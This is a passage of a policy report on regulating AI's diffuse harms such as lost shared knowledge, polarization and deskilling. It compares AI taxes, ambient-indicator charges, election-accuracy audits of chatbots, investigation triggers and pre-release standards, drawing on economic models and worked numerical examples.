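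None of these measures targets shared knowledge, polarization or lost skills. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that lawmakers have started arguing about which tax to adopt before deciding what it should achieve.

Faivre and Cen's July 2026 survey of AI taxes offers a way to make that decision by distinguishing three aims: discouraging harm, sharing AI's gains and costs more fairly, and paying for regulation. A tax meant to discourage harm should fall as close as possible to the harmful activity, while one meant to share the gains can fall on profits. Faivre and Cen do not recommend a single tax.

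Much of their survey concerns ways to avoid such taxes. A tax on AI services that customers buy does not cover the computing used to train models, and it encourages large customers to build their own systems. A tax on rented computing power encourages companies to own data centres. If the tax starts at a certain model size, developers can build models just below it. Faivre and Cen suggest that a government could instead charge the AI tax to anyone who advertises an AI product. Companies would then have a reason not to exaggerate how much AI they use.

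Small differences in the proxy can also change what companies do. Suppose a government gives tax credits to AI developers that pay the writers and artists whose work they train on. If the credit depends on the total amount paid, developers will favour a few large licensing deals, but if it depends on the number of people paid, they will make many small payments.

### Harms that should not have a price

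Faivre and Cen doubt that taxes suit harms that violate people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects loan applicants because of their race, and the bank pays a $500 tax for each one. If fixing the system would cost $700 per rejected applicant, the bank saves money by continuing to discriminate. If the harm were factory smoke and $500 were the true damage, economists would call that outcome efficient. But a right is supposed to protect each applicant even when protecting her costs more than the damage. Faivre and Cen add that a victim's loss may be so much greater than any feasible payment that a tax would trivialise it.

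Covert political persuasion comes closer to violating a right than any other harm in this report. Someone who accepts a tax on scrolling could reasonably object to a tax on secretly manipulating voters, because it would let a company pay for permission to do it. That objection is weaker for a tax on harm to shared knowledge, because nobody has a right to have strangers answer questions on a forum.

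### A tax rate that comes from a model

Governments can calculate a tax rate without measuring the damage if they trust a model of how it arises. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) does this for automation. When a firm replaces a worker with AI, the worker has less to spend, so other firms lose sales too.

In the model, w is the wage for a task, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore costs the industry ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales. If N identical firms share the loss, the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N. The right tax per automated task is the part that falls on its rivals:

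τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with λ at 0.5, η at 0.3 and AI costing 30% of the wage. If the wage for a task is $100, AI saves the firm $70 but costs the industry $35 in sales. With seven firms, the one that automates loses $5 of those sales and its rivals lose $30, so the tax is $30. Without the tax, the firms automate almost twice as many tasks as would maximise their combined profit. A tax on profits would not help, because taking the same percentage of profit from every option does not change which one is most profitable. The advertising tax left the hostile feed in place for the same reason.

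Statisticians can estimate wages, spending and re-employment, so nobody has to trace a lost sale to a particular layoff. But the tax is very sensitive to η, the share of their old wages that displaced workers recover. If they recover 90%, the tax falls from $30 to about $4. If their new jobs pay 10% more, the formula gives a subsidy of about $4.

The formula also depends on what the model counts as a loss. In the basic version, firms produce the same amount of goods however much they automate, and lower spending reduces prices. Buyers benefit from the lower prices, but the model counts only profits and money wages, so a tax based on it could be too high.

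Collecting the tax would require a record of which tasks each firm has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records. A firm could avoid the tax by closing a department and buying the same work from a new supplier that had never employed people to do it.

Economists could similarly try to derive a tax on AI advice from Acemoglu and colleagues' knowledge model, but they would first need the missing estimate of how strongly effort responds to its return.

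### What companies neglect when one harm is taxed

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, stronger rewards for the measured ones draw effort away from the rest. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity or kindness. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the best rewards for the measured tasks may be weak, or even zero.

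The same can happen when a government taxes one of a company's harms. Suppose an AI company has ten safety teams. Some reduce hostile posts, which a regulator counts, and others reduce subtly wrong medical advice, which nobody counts. If n teams work on one of these problems, they prevent 20n − n² million dollars of harm a year, so each extra team prevents less harm than the one before.

| | Teams on hostile posts | Teams on medical advice | Harm prevented |
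|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 5 | 5 | $75m + $75m = $150m |
| After a tax on hostile posts, same staff | 9 | 1 | $99m + $19m = $118m |
| After the tax, with four extra teams | 9 | 5 | $99m + $75m = $174m |

In the second row, the regulator sees a success because the harm prevented on its own measure rises from $75 million to $99 million, but total prevention falls by $32 million. This fall is not inevitable. If the company hires new people to reduce its tax bill and leaves the medical teams alone, as in the last row, everyone is better off.

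The case against taxing the measured harm is therefore strongest when a company has a fixed number of people who can work on safety, as may be true where specialists are scarce. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A regulator could apply this by requiring the company to keep its medical teams separate, whatever its tax bill.

### When the measure stops tracking the harm

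Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it to control behaviour. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about attempts to control the money supply.

In an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, a language model flagged a post if it had at least four of eight hostile traits. Suppose a government taxes every flagged post, and a platform replaces 100 posts that have four traits each with 130 posts that have three each. The number of taxed posts falls from 100 to zero, but the number of hostile traits users see falls only from 400 to 390. If hostility depends on the number of traits, the tax has barely reduced it.

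An algorithm that ranks posts by the money they earn after tax would favour posts with three traits, even if nobody at the company planned it. The original finding could still be correct, because the platform in the study had no reason to keep posts below four traits.

Charging for each trait would remove the jump at four, though platforms could still look for hostility that the language model fails to recognise. Regulators could also have human reviewers check random samples, and update the model when its scores no longer match the reviewers' judgments. Faivre and Cen warn that if AI systems earn tax discounts by passing safety benchmarks, a company may likewise learn to pass the test without reducing the risk.

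### Raising money for oversight

A tax that fails to discourage harm can still fund investigations of it. Faivre and Cen note that Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal year 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models. A 3% tax on $10 billion of AI sales would raise 30 times as much. Tax bills can also be easier to pass, because the Senate can approve them by a simple majority under a special budget procedure, whereas most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

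Revenue from such a tax reaches regulators only if the law directs it to them. Kiplinger reports that Virginia's data-centre tax goes into the state's general fund. Fees on tobacco companies are a better precedent, since they help pay for the federal agency that regulates tobacco.

If the aim is only to raise money, many economists would choose a different tax. Korinek's *Future tax policy* argues that governments should distinguish AI services sold to final consumers from AI that businesses use as productive capital. Taxing the second kind can raise the cost of everything a business makes. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation, a research group, prefers to tax the resulting profits. But Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A profits tax would therefore currently raise nothing from them.

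A low rate does little damage even if the tax falls on something harmless. In the generator example, a $30 tax on each hour a clean generator runs raises $1,050 a month and wastes $225, or about 21 cents per dollar raised. A $3 tax raises $145.50 and wastes $2.25, or less than 2 cents per dollar. A broad tax at a low rate also raises money more steadily than a levy on harmful posts, which would bring in less for the regulator as platforms removed those posts.

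## Indicators of the overall state, and charges tied to them

A fertiliser tax falls on what farmers buy because nobody can meter what runs off their fields. But an inspector can easily measure the phosphorus, a nutrient in fertiliser, in the lake below. That reading is an ambient indicator, which measures the state of a shared resource rather than any one farm's contribution to it. Economists have designed some charges based on such readings that need no estimate of the damage, and others that need no record of who caused it.

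### A target in place of a damage estimate

Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, doubted that anyone could calculate most Pigouvian taxes. Even a perfect measurement of today's damage would not give the correct tax. If each unit of a factory's output does 50 cents of damage now but would do only 20 cents once the factory had installed the right smoke controls, the correct tax is 20 cents, which nobody can observe beforehand.

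They proposed that a government first decide politically what state of the environment is acceptable, such as a minimum level of oxygen in a river. It would then charge every polluter the same amount per unit of waste and raise the charge until the river met the standard. Officials would have to measure the river and the waste, but they wouldn't have to put a money value on damage such as dead fish.

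Suppose two factories each emit 40 tonnes of sulphur dioxide and the government wants to halve the total. Factory A's cost of removing a tonne starts near zero and rises by $1 with each tonne removed, while Factory B's rises by $3. A charge of $15 a tonne leads A to remove 15 tonnes and B to remove 5, which is half the government's target. The government doubles the charge, and they remove 30 and 10. Removing those 40 tonnes costs the factories about $600, whereas an order to remove 20 tonnes each would have cost them about $800. The total is lower under the charge because A, which can remove most tonnes for less, removes more of them. Baumol and Oates proved that a uniform charge reaches a target for total emissions at the lowest total cost, as long as firms minimise their costs and cannot influence the rate.

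The target may still be wrong. Baumol and Oates therefore wanted governments to use the method sparingly, where an activity clearly does a lot of harm and people can reduce it without great expense. Polarization does not meet the first condition, because AI could be reducing it. Shared knowledge comes closer, since hardly anyone wants less of it, but restricting AI advice to protect it could be very expensive. The method also still requires measuring each factory's emissions.

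### Charging every farm for the whole lake

Segerson, in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1985, though economists usually cite the 1988 version), showed how to do without those meters. Every farm pays t(x − T), where t is the rate, x is the pollution measured in the lake and T is the target. When the lake is cleaner than the target, each farm receives a credit. A regulator can add a fixed penalty for missing the target, or use the penalty alone.

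Take two farms beside one lake. The first kilogram of phosphorus that a farm lets run off is worth about $100 to it, in fertiliser it need not apply more carefully, and each further kilogram is worth $2 less. Each kilogram does $30 of damage, so the best outcome is 35 kilograms from each farm. The inspector sees only the total, q₁ + q₂. With t at $30 and the target at 70, the first farm earns:

100q₁ − q₁² − 30(q₁ + q₂ − 70)

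One more kilogram of runoff earns the farm 100 − 2q₁ dollars and adds $30 to its bill, so the farm stops at 35 kilograms. The neighbour's runoff, q₂, changes the farm's bill but not this decision.

| First farm's runoff | Second farm's runoff | Charge on each farm | First farm's earnings | Second farm's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 kg | 35 kg | $0 | $2,275 | $2,275 |
| 35 kg | 50 kg | $450 | $1,825 | $2,050 |
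| 50 kg | 50 kg | $900 | $1,600 | $1,600 |

A farm earns $225 more by cutting its runoff from 50 kilograms to 35, whatever its neighbour does. If the two farms instead split a single charge of $30 per kilogram, each would pay only $15 for its own extra kilogram and would cut its runoff only to 42.5 kilograms. Segerson prevents this free-riding by charging each farm the full $30, so the government collects $60 for every $30 of damage.

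The credits create a different problem by rewarding the farms for agreeing to cut their runoff too far. If each farm cut its runoff to 20 kilograms, the lake would be 30 kilograms below the target and each farm would receive $900. Their earnings would rise to $2,500 each, but the government would pay out $1,800 and society would be $450 worse off than at the best outcome.

Segerson's scheme also needs more information than Baumol and Oates's. To set the best rates, a regulator has to estimate the damage, each farm's costs and how each farm's efforts affect the lake. The regulator can avoid most of this by combining the two methods, charging everyone for the total and adjusting the rate until the lake meets the target.

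### Students in the laboratory, farmers in Florida

Vossler, Suter and Poe tested this combination on 160 students in groups of four (*Experimental evidence on dynamic pollution tax policies*, 2013). Each student chose an output that earned money and counted as pollution. The tax rose after any round in which the group exceeded its pollution target and fell after any round in which it stayed below. Students paid tax on their own pollution in some versions and on the group's total in others. By the final rounds, average pollution was statistically indistinguishable from the target in every version.

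The tax rates were much less predictable. A regulator who knew the students' costs would have set the rate at 2,400 units of the experiment's currency, but where students paid tax on the group's total pollution, the final rate was between about 620 and 1,290. Vossler and colleagues explain that some students polluted less than the current rate justified to bring down future rates. This undermines the lowest-cost result, because firms that plan ahead cut pollution more than identical firms that don't. Large AI companies would very likely plan ahead, so a low rate would not prove that they could meet the target cheaply.

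Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, also found that these charges brought pollution close to the best level when participants could not talk to one another and so could not collude.

Real examples are scarce, but Vossler and colleagues name one, Florida's Everglades Forever Act, which ties changes in a tax rate to an environmental outcome. Farmers pay the tax by the acre, and the money must go toward the restoration plan, according to a 2013 Florida Senate analysis. The Florida Farm Bureau (2026), a farmers' lobby, says the programme covers roughly 474,000 acres and that farmers have invested more than $500 million through the tax and projects on their own land. Florida had a single pollutant to measure, and its legislature had found that the water flowing into the Everglades contained too much of it.

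### Paying for what others did

In the second row of the table, the farm that cut its runoff pays $450 because its neighbour did not, and it ends up poorer than the neighbour. *Experimental Evidence on Policy Approaches That Link Agricultural Subsidies to Water Quality* (Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer, 2019) reports that critics of collective charges have mostly objected to penalising individuals for a group's result. Bad weather can also push a lake over its target even when every farm has cut its runoff.

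They tested a gentler version, in which participants lost some or all of a subsidy if pollution exceeded the target. It worked about as well as a tax. In another version, anyone who installed a verified clean technology kept the whole subsidy. This is fairer and reduced pollution by a similar amount, but it cost more because participants bought the technology even when they had cheaper ways to cut pollution. A state could attach similar conditions to a benefit AI companies already receive, such as Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment. The threat stops working once a company has lost the whole benefit, because further harm then costs it nothing.

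Collective payment can also create legal problems. Segerson warned that charging polluters different rates could count as illegal taxation, yet her scheme may require different rates when one farm's runoff does more harm than another's. If a court regarded the charge as a punishment, companies could object that the law generally punishes people only for their own conduct. Companies that all pay for the same total may also gain by agreeing to limit their output, as the two farms did, but competition law usually prohibits such agreements between competitors.

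### What would have to hold for AI

Segerson's scheme suits a small group of polluters. With 1,000 farms, the government would collect $30,000 for every $30 of damage, and no farm could do much to avoid a fixed penalty. The scheme fits AI better in this respect, because a few large companies run the most popular chatbots. But people can also run open-weight models on their own computers, and any harm from those would raise the large companies' bills.

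Companies would also have to trust the index. Suppose a government surveys 1,000 people to estimate the average gap between how they rate their own party and the other one, and charges companies based on the result. If the gap has a standard deviation of 40 degrees across people, sampling error alone could make the estimate wrong by about 2.5 degrees in either direction. The best-tested changes to social media feeds moved the average gap by about 1.5 degrees. Surveying 25,000 people would reduce the margin of error to about half a degree.

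A larger sample would not remove the effects of elections, wars and recessions. Suppose each company pays $500 million for every degree by which the national gap exceeds a target, and one company can narrow the gap by 0.1 degrees for $40 million. That would cut its charge by $50 million. If a bitter election then widens the gap by three degrees, the company's charge rises by $1.5 billion. The company still has a reason to spend the $40 million, but its charge depends far more on the election than on its own conduct. The government could try to subtract the election's effect, but it would need the baseline that researchers have struggled to establish.

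Companies must also know how to improve the indicator. Farmers know that using less fertiliser reduces runoff, but nobody knows which change to a chatbot would persuade programmers to post their solutions in public again. A company might therefore pay people to post, which could produce useful answers or many worthless ones.

### Auditing what chatbots tell voters

An accuracy audit, in which researchers ask chatbots questions with known answers, is the easiest candidate indicator to run. The researchers also know which company's product gave each answer, so a regulator could charge each company separately.

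*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June 2026 on voting in ten US states. In English, 71% of answers to general voter questions were accurate and complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 89%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64% and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. In Spanish the overall figure fell to 55%, so an index of English answers alone would miss much of the problem. Each model answered 150 general voter questions in English, once each, so chance could easily move a score of 64% by eight points.

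Other audits gave very different results. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok by the company Forum AI.

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Election answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| States United, January and February 2026 | A factual error | 0% |
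| ISD, June 2026 | Inaccurate or outdated information | 12% |
| ISD, June 2026 | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete information | 29% |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The questions and chatbots differed too, but the definition of failure matters. ChatGPT made no factual errors in the States United test, yet it left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. If a charge depended on the score, companies would argue for the narrowest definition and their critics for the broadest.

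### The interface can change the score

Researchers can type questions into a chatbot as the public does, or send them in bulk through a developer interface (API), which gives software direct access to the model. ISD used the API for five of its six models. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that answers obtained through an API may lack the consumer product's election safeguards. Meta raised a similar objection in 2024. When Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported an API test, a Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public did not use that model to ask about elections. Proof News replied that many apps use these interfaces, so voters may be using them without knowing it.

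In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their APIs and their chatbot interfaces. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between two successive versions of the model. Copying the consumer products' published instructions and settings into the API did not reliably close the gap.

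The consumer chatbots did worse, which is the opposite of what the companies' complaint implies. But Wang and colleagues did not ask about voting and tried to keep web search off, whereas ISD had it on. An API test could therefore make a chatbot look better or worse on voting questions than it is. If companies paid $10 million for each percentage point of wrong answers, a 3.4-point gap would change a company's bill by $34 million without any change in what voters read.

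Testing the consumer product does not give a stable measure either. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that companies often update models without announcing it. During the States United study, Google began replacing its written election summaries with lists of links. The summaries had mentioned an official state election site 55.6% of the time, but the lists never did. A regulator could detect such changes by testing often. Fortune (2025) reports that Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 campaign and collected more than 16 million answers.

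Even a perfect audit of a chatbot's answers doesn't measure what people believe after reading them. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a study in which researching political issues with AI increased people's knowledge about as much as internet search did. A regulator worried about shared knowledge should care more about that result than about a chatbot's error rate, but responsibility for changes in what people know is harder to divide among companies.

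### Measuring skills, contributions and trust

Hospitals could check for lost skills by having doctors work without AI on randomly chosen days, which would avoid some of the doubts about the Polish colonoscopy study. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 25%, they would need about 3,400 examinations before the fall and 3,400 after it. If AI raises detection by 4.9 points, as in the American data, doctors would miss growths in about 170 more patients in each round of testing than they would with AI. Testing doctors on recorded examinations would spare patients this risk, though doctors may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested. Neither test would cover people who left the profession or never entered it.

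Counts of human contributions to public knowledge are much cheaper, because websites already keep them. But as the Stack Overflow figures showed, a count gives a basic question the same weight as an advanced one. It also misses answers shared in private chat groups and may include posts written by chatbots. A panel of experts could grade a random sample for originality and usefulness, but that would add cost and disagreement.

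Repeated surveys of trust in news, science or elections could reveal changes that no website records. But higher trust is not always better, because readers should trust a newspaper less if it starts publishing unchecked AI text. A government that rewarded high trust would favor readers not noticing the change. Surveys are more useful if they also test whether people can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, though they still would not show whether AI caused a decline.

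### Triggers instead of charges

An indicator too crude to set a charge may still be good enough to start an investigation. US air-pollution law has worked in a similar way since 1970. As *Instrumental Variables Estimation of a Generalized Correlated Random Coefficients Model* (2013) explains, the Environmental Protection Agency designates the counties that miss national air-quality standards, and firms there face much stricter rules. The reading on a county's monitor does not determine how much any firm pays.

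A law could require a regulator to investigate a chatbot if more than 10% of its answers about voting were wrong in two audits in a row. If a satisfactory chatbot has a one in ten chance of exceeding the limit in a single audit, it has about a one in a hundred chance of exceeding it in two in a row, provided that the errors are independent. Waiting for a second audit delays the response to a real problem, so the regulator should run it within days of the first when an election is close. A false alarm would lead to an investigation rather than a large bill, and the company would have less to gain from manipulating the score, which weakens the effect of Goodhart's law.

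If an indicator tracks something shared, such as the volume of useful public answers, a fall below a set threshold could require the regulator to find out the cause before deciding whether anyone should pay. People might have moved to another forum, for example. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for officials to ignore a decline, but they still have to decide how to respond.

A trigger can also activate a charge. Segerson and Wu (2006) analysed a policy that lets polluters first try to meet a target voluntarily and taxes them on total pollution only if they fail. In their model, the threat of the tax can lead polluters to meet the target at the lowest cost without the government ever collecting it, though this depends on the tax's design and whether the government can apply it retroactively.

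Several bodies already collect data that such triggers could use. ISD and States United audit election answers, AISI studies users, and the Pew Research Center surveys how many Americans use chatbots. Wang and colleagues have released a free tool for monitoring chatbots through their public websites. The Wikimedia Foundation and Stack Overflow hold records of contributions to their own sites. EU law gives some researchers access to data from the largest platforms, but elsewhere researchers often depend on what companies choose to provide. Meta offered no API comparable to its rivals', so ISD's analysts had to enter every question into its chatbot by hand. A trigger that depends on a company's goodwill or a charity's grant could fail when a regulator needs it, so a government that adopts one should also fund the measurements and secure a legal right to the data.

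## Standards and tests before release

A trigger takes effect only after an indicator has moved, which may be too late for a harm that is hard to reverse. An ex ante standard is a design or performance rule that a product or firm has to meet before any harm occurs. Inspectors can enforce it without showing that anyone was hurt, but someone has to decide what the rule should require while the harm is still poorly understood.

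### When rules work better than lawsuits

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors that determine whether society should control a risk by lawsuits or by rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

A homeowner who cuts down a tree knows better than any official whether it might hit the neighbour's garage, so it makes sense to leave the precautions to him and make him pay if he gets them wrong. Relying on lawsuits also costs less than inspection, because courts get involved only after an accident, whereas inspectors have to check firms that would never have caused one. But officials may know more about a risk that takes medical or ecological expertise to detect.

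| | Shared knowledge | Polarization | Lost skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows most about the risk | Probably forums and researchers, not AI companies | Platforms, which can experiment on their own feeds | Employers, if they test staff without AI |
| Could the injurer pay? | Not if a whole field's knowledge collapsed | Large companies could, if the effects are small | Usually, for one injured patient |
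| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Almost certain | Almost certain | High, though an injured patient can sue a hospital |
| Which is cheaper to run | Unclear, because nobody knows what to require | Rules, if they cover only a few large platforms | Lawsuits, because testing every worker is expensive |

The third row matters most for shared knowledge and polarization. A platform may know more than any regulator about how its feed affects hostility, but it has little financial reason to act on that knowledge if nobody can sue. The case is less clear for lost skills, because a hospital that expects malpractice claims has some reason to keep its doctors competent.

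### Why Shavell favours using both

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), firms differ in how much harm an accident would do. Each firm knows the harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how that harm is distributed across firms, so it has to set one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Under liability, more dangerous firms take more care, but most take too little because they might escape a lawsuit or go bankrupt.

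A regulator can set a lower standard if firms also face liability. The standard makes every firm take some care, and the threat of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous firms to take more. In Shavell's example, an accident does between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. The best standard without liability would require each firm to spend $86.12 on care.

| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better method if used alone | Best standard if used together | Firms that do only what the standard requires |
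|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Standard | $86.12 | All of them |

In the last row, liability is too weak to make any firm do more than the standard requires. It is weaker still for AI's more diffuse harms. If the chance of a lawsuit were 1%, then without a standard, even a firm that could do $100,000 of harm and could pay for it would spend only about $46 on care.

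The argument for using regulation and liability together therefore applies best to harms with an identifiable victim, such as a teenager with depression or a patient whose doctor missed a growth. Shavell notes that complying with a regulation does not generally protect a firm from lawsuits, so those victims could still sue. Weakened shared knowledge has no identifiable victim, so regulators would have to set the standard for it as if lawsuits did not exist.

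### A limit or a charge

A regulator who acts in advance can either limit a harmful activity or charge for it. If the regulator knew every cost and benefit, both would give the same result. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) shows which is better when the regulator is unsure of those costs and benefits.

Suppose a factory can remove pollution from its smoke. C″ is how fast the cost of removing another tonne rises, and B″ is how fast the benefit of removing another tonne changes. B″ is negative if each tonne removed helps less than the one before. The variance σ² measures how wrong the regulator may be about the cost of another tonne. The expected gain from using a charge instead of a limit is:

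Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

Suppose the thirtieth tonne of a factory's pollution costs $30 on average to remove, and each further tonne costs $1 more than the one before. The cost of every tonne may turn out to be $10 higher or lower. The regulator can order the factory to remove 30 tonnes or charge it $30 for each tonne it emits. Under the charge, the factory removes 20 tonnes if costs are high and 40 if they are low.

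| Benefit of removing another tonne | Expected loss with a $30 charge | Expected loss with a 30-tonne order | Gain from using the charge (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $30 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| $30 at the thirtieth tonne, falling by $3 a tonne | $112.50 | $12.50 | −$100 |
| $20 or $40, whatever the cost turns out to be | $50 | $100 | $50 |
| $40 when the cost is high, $20 when it is low | $50 | $0 | −$50 |

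The charge does better in the first row because the factory adjusts to its true costs. The order does better in the second, where removing too little pollution does a lot of harm and removing too much is wasteful.

In the third row, the regulator is unsure of the benefit as well as the cost. The added uncertainty raises the expected loss by $50 under either policy, so it gives no reason to prefer one. Not knowing how much damage AI does is therefore not, by itself, a reason for governments to limit AI instead of taxing it, though people sometimes argue that it is.

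Uncertainty about the benefit does matter if the benefit and the cost move together, as in the last row. The formula must then subtract their covariance divided by C″. Weitzman put this in a footnote, and economists generally treated uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant to the choice for two decades before Stavins (1996) returned to the point in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*.

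A required minimum of practice may work better than a charge when doctors lose skills by relying on AI. Days without AI would cost the most at hospitals whose doctors have lost the most skill, but those doctors may also need the practice most. If the government charged hospitals for neglecting practice, the worst-affected ones might pay the charge and continue to neglect it. A required minimum would make their doctors practice too.

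Shared knowledge resembles the second row if there is a tipping point, because the harm rises steeply near it. But a limit helps only if the regulator sets it on the safe side of the tipping point, which nobody has located. For polarization, a charge would be better in principle if each increase in hostility does about the same harm.

A charge also has an advantage when many firms face different costs, since those that can cut pollution cheaply cut the most. But Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, finds that emissions permits, which limit the total, are more efficient than taxes when regulators cannot put probabilities on how fast the cost of cutting emissions rises. This kind of uncertainty applies to AI at least as much as to the climate.

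All of this assumes that the regulator can measure what it charges for. Weitzman mentions an open-pit mine whose pollutants seep into the ground, where metering them would be difficult or impossible. An inspector can still easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. For most of AI's hard-to-measure harms, this difference is a stronger reason to prefer standards than anything in the formula.

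### Requiring the best known design

The US Clean Water Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base many discharge limits on what the best available technology can achieve at a cost the industry can afford. The agency has to consider that cost but does not have to show that the damage avoided is worth more. When it set new limits for steam power plants in 2015, it estimated costs of $480 million a year and benefits of $451 million to $566 million, so the limits could have either passed or failed a strict cost-benefit test.

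Technology standards have the well-known weakness of giving an industry a reason not to look for a better filter, because if a firm invents one, regulators may make every firm install it.

The equivalent for AI would be a required default setting. A law could make chatbots give hints instead of finished answers on student accounts, or make social media platforms show fewer hostile posts unless a user chooses otherwise. Compliance with such rules is easy to check. A mistaken default also does less damage than a mistaken ban, because people can switch it off.

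A few laws of this type exist. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots, by default, to remind users known to be minors at least every three hours to take a break. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Judging by the experiments with chronological feeds, that option may do little to reduce political hostility.

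Regulators also need evidence about which design is best, and trials of AI tutors have had conflicting results. A law that required hints everywhere could lock in the worse design for some students.

### Limiting the result

A performance limit sets what a product must achieve and leaves the method to the manufacturer. US rules completed in 2014 limit how much smog-forming pollution new cars may emit per mile. The EPA estimated that they would add about $72 to the price of a car in 2025. A carmaker can improve the engine, the catalytic converter or both, so it has a reason to look for the cheapest way to meet the limit.

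A regulator could forbid the release of a chatbot that gets more than 5% of factual questions about voting wrong. That rule would need a test that everyone accepts, but existing election audits define failure in different ways. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy from systems it classes as high-risk, but gives no number.

Limits on polarization or lost skills would be harder to write. Regulators can measure a car's emissions on a test track, but a laboratory test can't capture a chatbot's effect on hostility, because that effect varies with who uses the chatbot, what they ask and what their friends are using.

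The AI Act also bans systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover covert political persuasion. But the regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely, so it would still face much of the measurement problem that a standard is supposed to avoid.

### Protecting a minimum

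A safe minimum standard keeps a resource above the level at which it might be lost for good, unless the cost of doing so is unacceptable. The US Endangered Species Act comes close to such a standard. In 1978 the Supreme Court halted the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee, on which Congress had spent more than $100 million, because the dam threatened a fish called the snail darter. Congress exempted the dam the following year, and in 2025 biologists reported that the snail darter was not a separate species.

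The law could work without anyone putting a price on the fish. But Congress still had to decide when the cost was too high, and the biology behind that decision was wrong.

A rule requiring people to practise without AI would set a safe minimum for human skills. US rules already require something similar of airline pilots, who must practise flying by hand in simulators, including departures and arrivals. No comparable requirement appears to exist for doctors who use AI.

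Suppose a rule required a hospital that performs 10,000 colonoscopies a year to do a tenth of them without AI. If AI helps as much as it did in the American data, doctors would miss growths in about 49 more patients a year. The rule would be worth it only if it prevented a larger loss when the AI failed, and nobody knows whether a tenth is enough to preserve doctors' skill. Practice on recorded cases would avoid this harm to patients, if it preserves the skill as well as real examinations do.

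The cap on AI accuracy in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues is a minimum of this sort for shared knowledge. A regulator who cannot specify a design, a result or a minimum can instead require companies to manage the risk themselves.

### When developers are more optimistic than regulators

Standards can also govern who gets to use a product while its risks are still unclear. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that thinks its AI is safer than society thinks it is. The two sides honestly disagree about a risk that nobody has measured.

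Suppose releasing a product is worth 12 units, but it may do 100 units of harm to other people. The developer puts the chance of that harm at 5%, and society puts it at 20%.

| | Expected harm | Expected result of release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, taxed on harm that occurs | 5 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| Society | 20 | 12 − 20 = −8 |

A tax on realised harm would make the developer pay 100 units if the harm occurred. The developer thinks it will probably never have to pay, so its expected bill is only 5 units, and it releases a product that society expects to do more harm than good. The tax fails even though the rate is correct and the developer can afford the full bill.

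A tax set in advance at society's estimate would cost the developer 20 units whatever the developer believed, and would stop this release. But in an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) found that such taxes can lead to too much experimentation before a release.

Suppose a beta test (a trial with a limited group of users) can reveal whether a product is harmful, and that full release is worth 12 if the product is harmless. The developer puts the chance that it is harmless at 95%, so it values a decisive test at 11.4. Society puts the chance at 80% and values the same test at 9.6. A tax can make the developer pay for the expected harm to outsiders during the test, but the developer still values the results more than society does, so it wants a bigger test.

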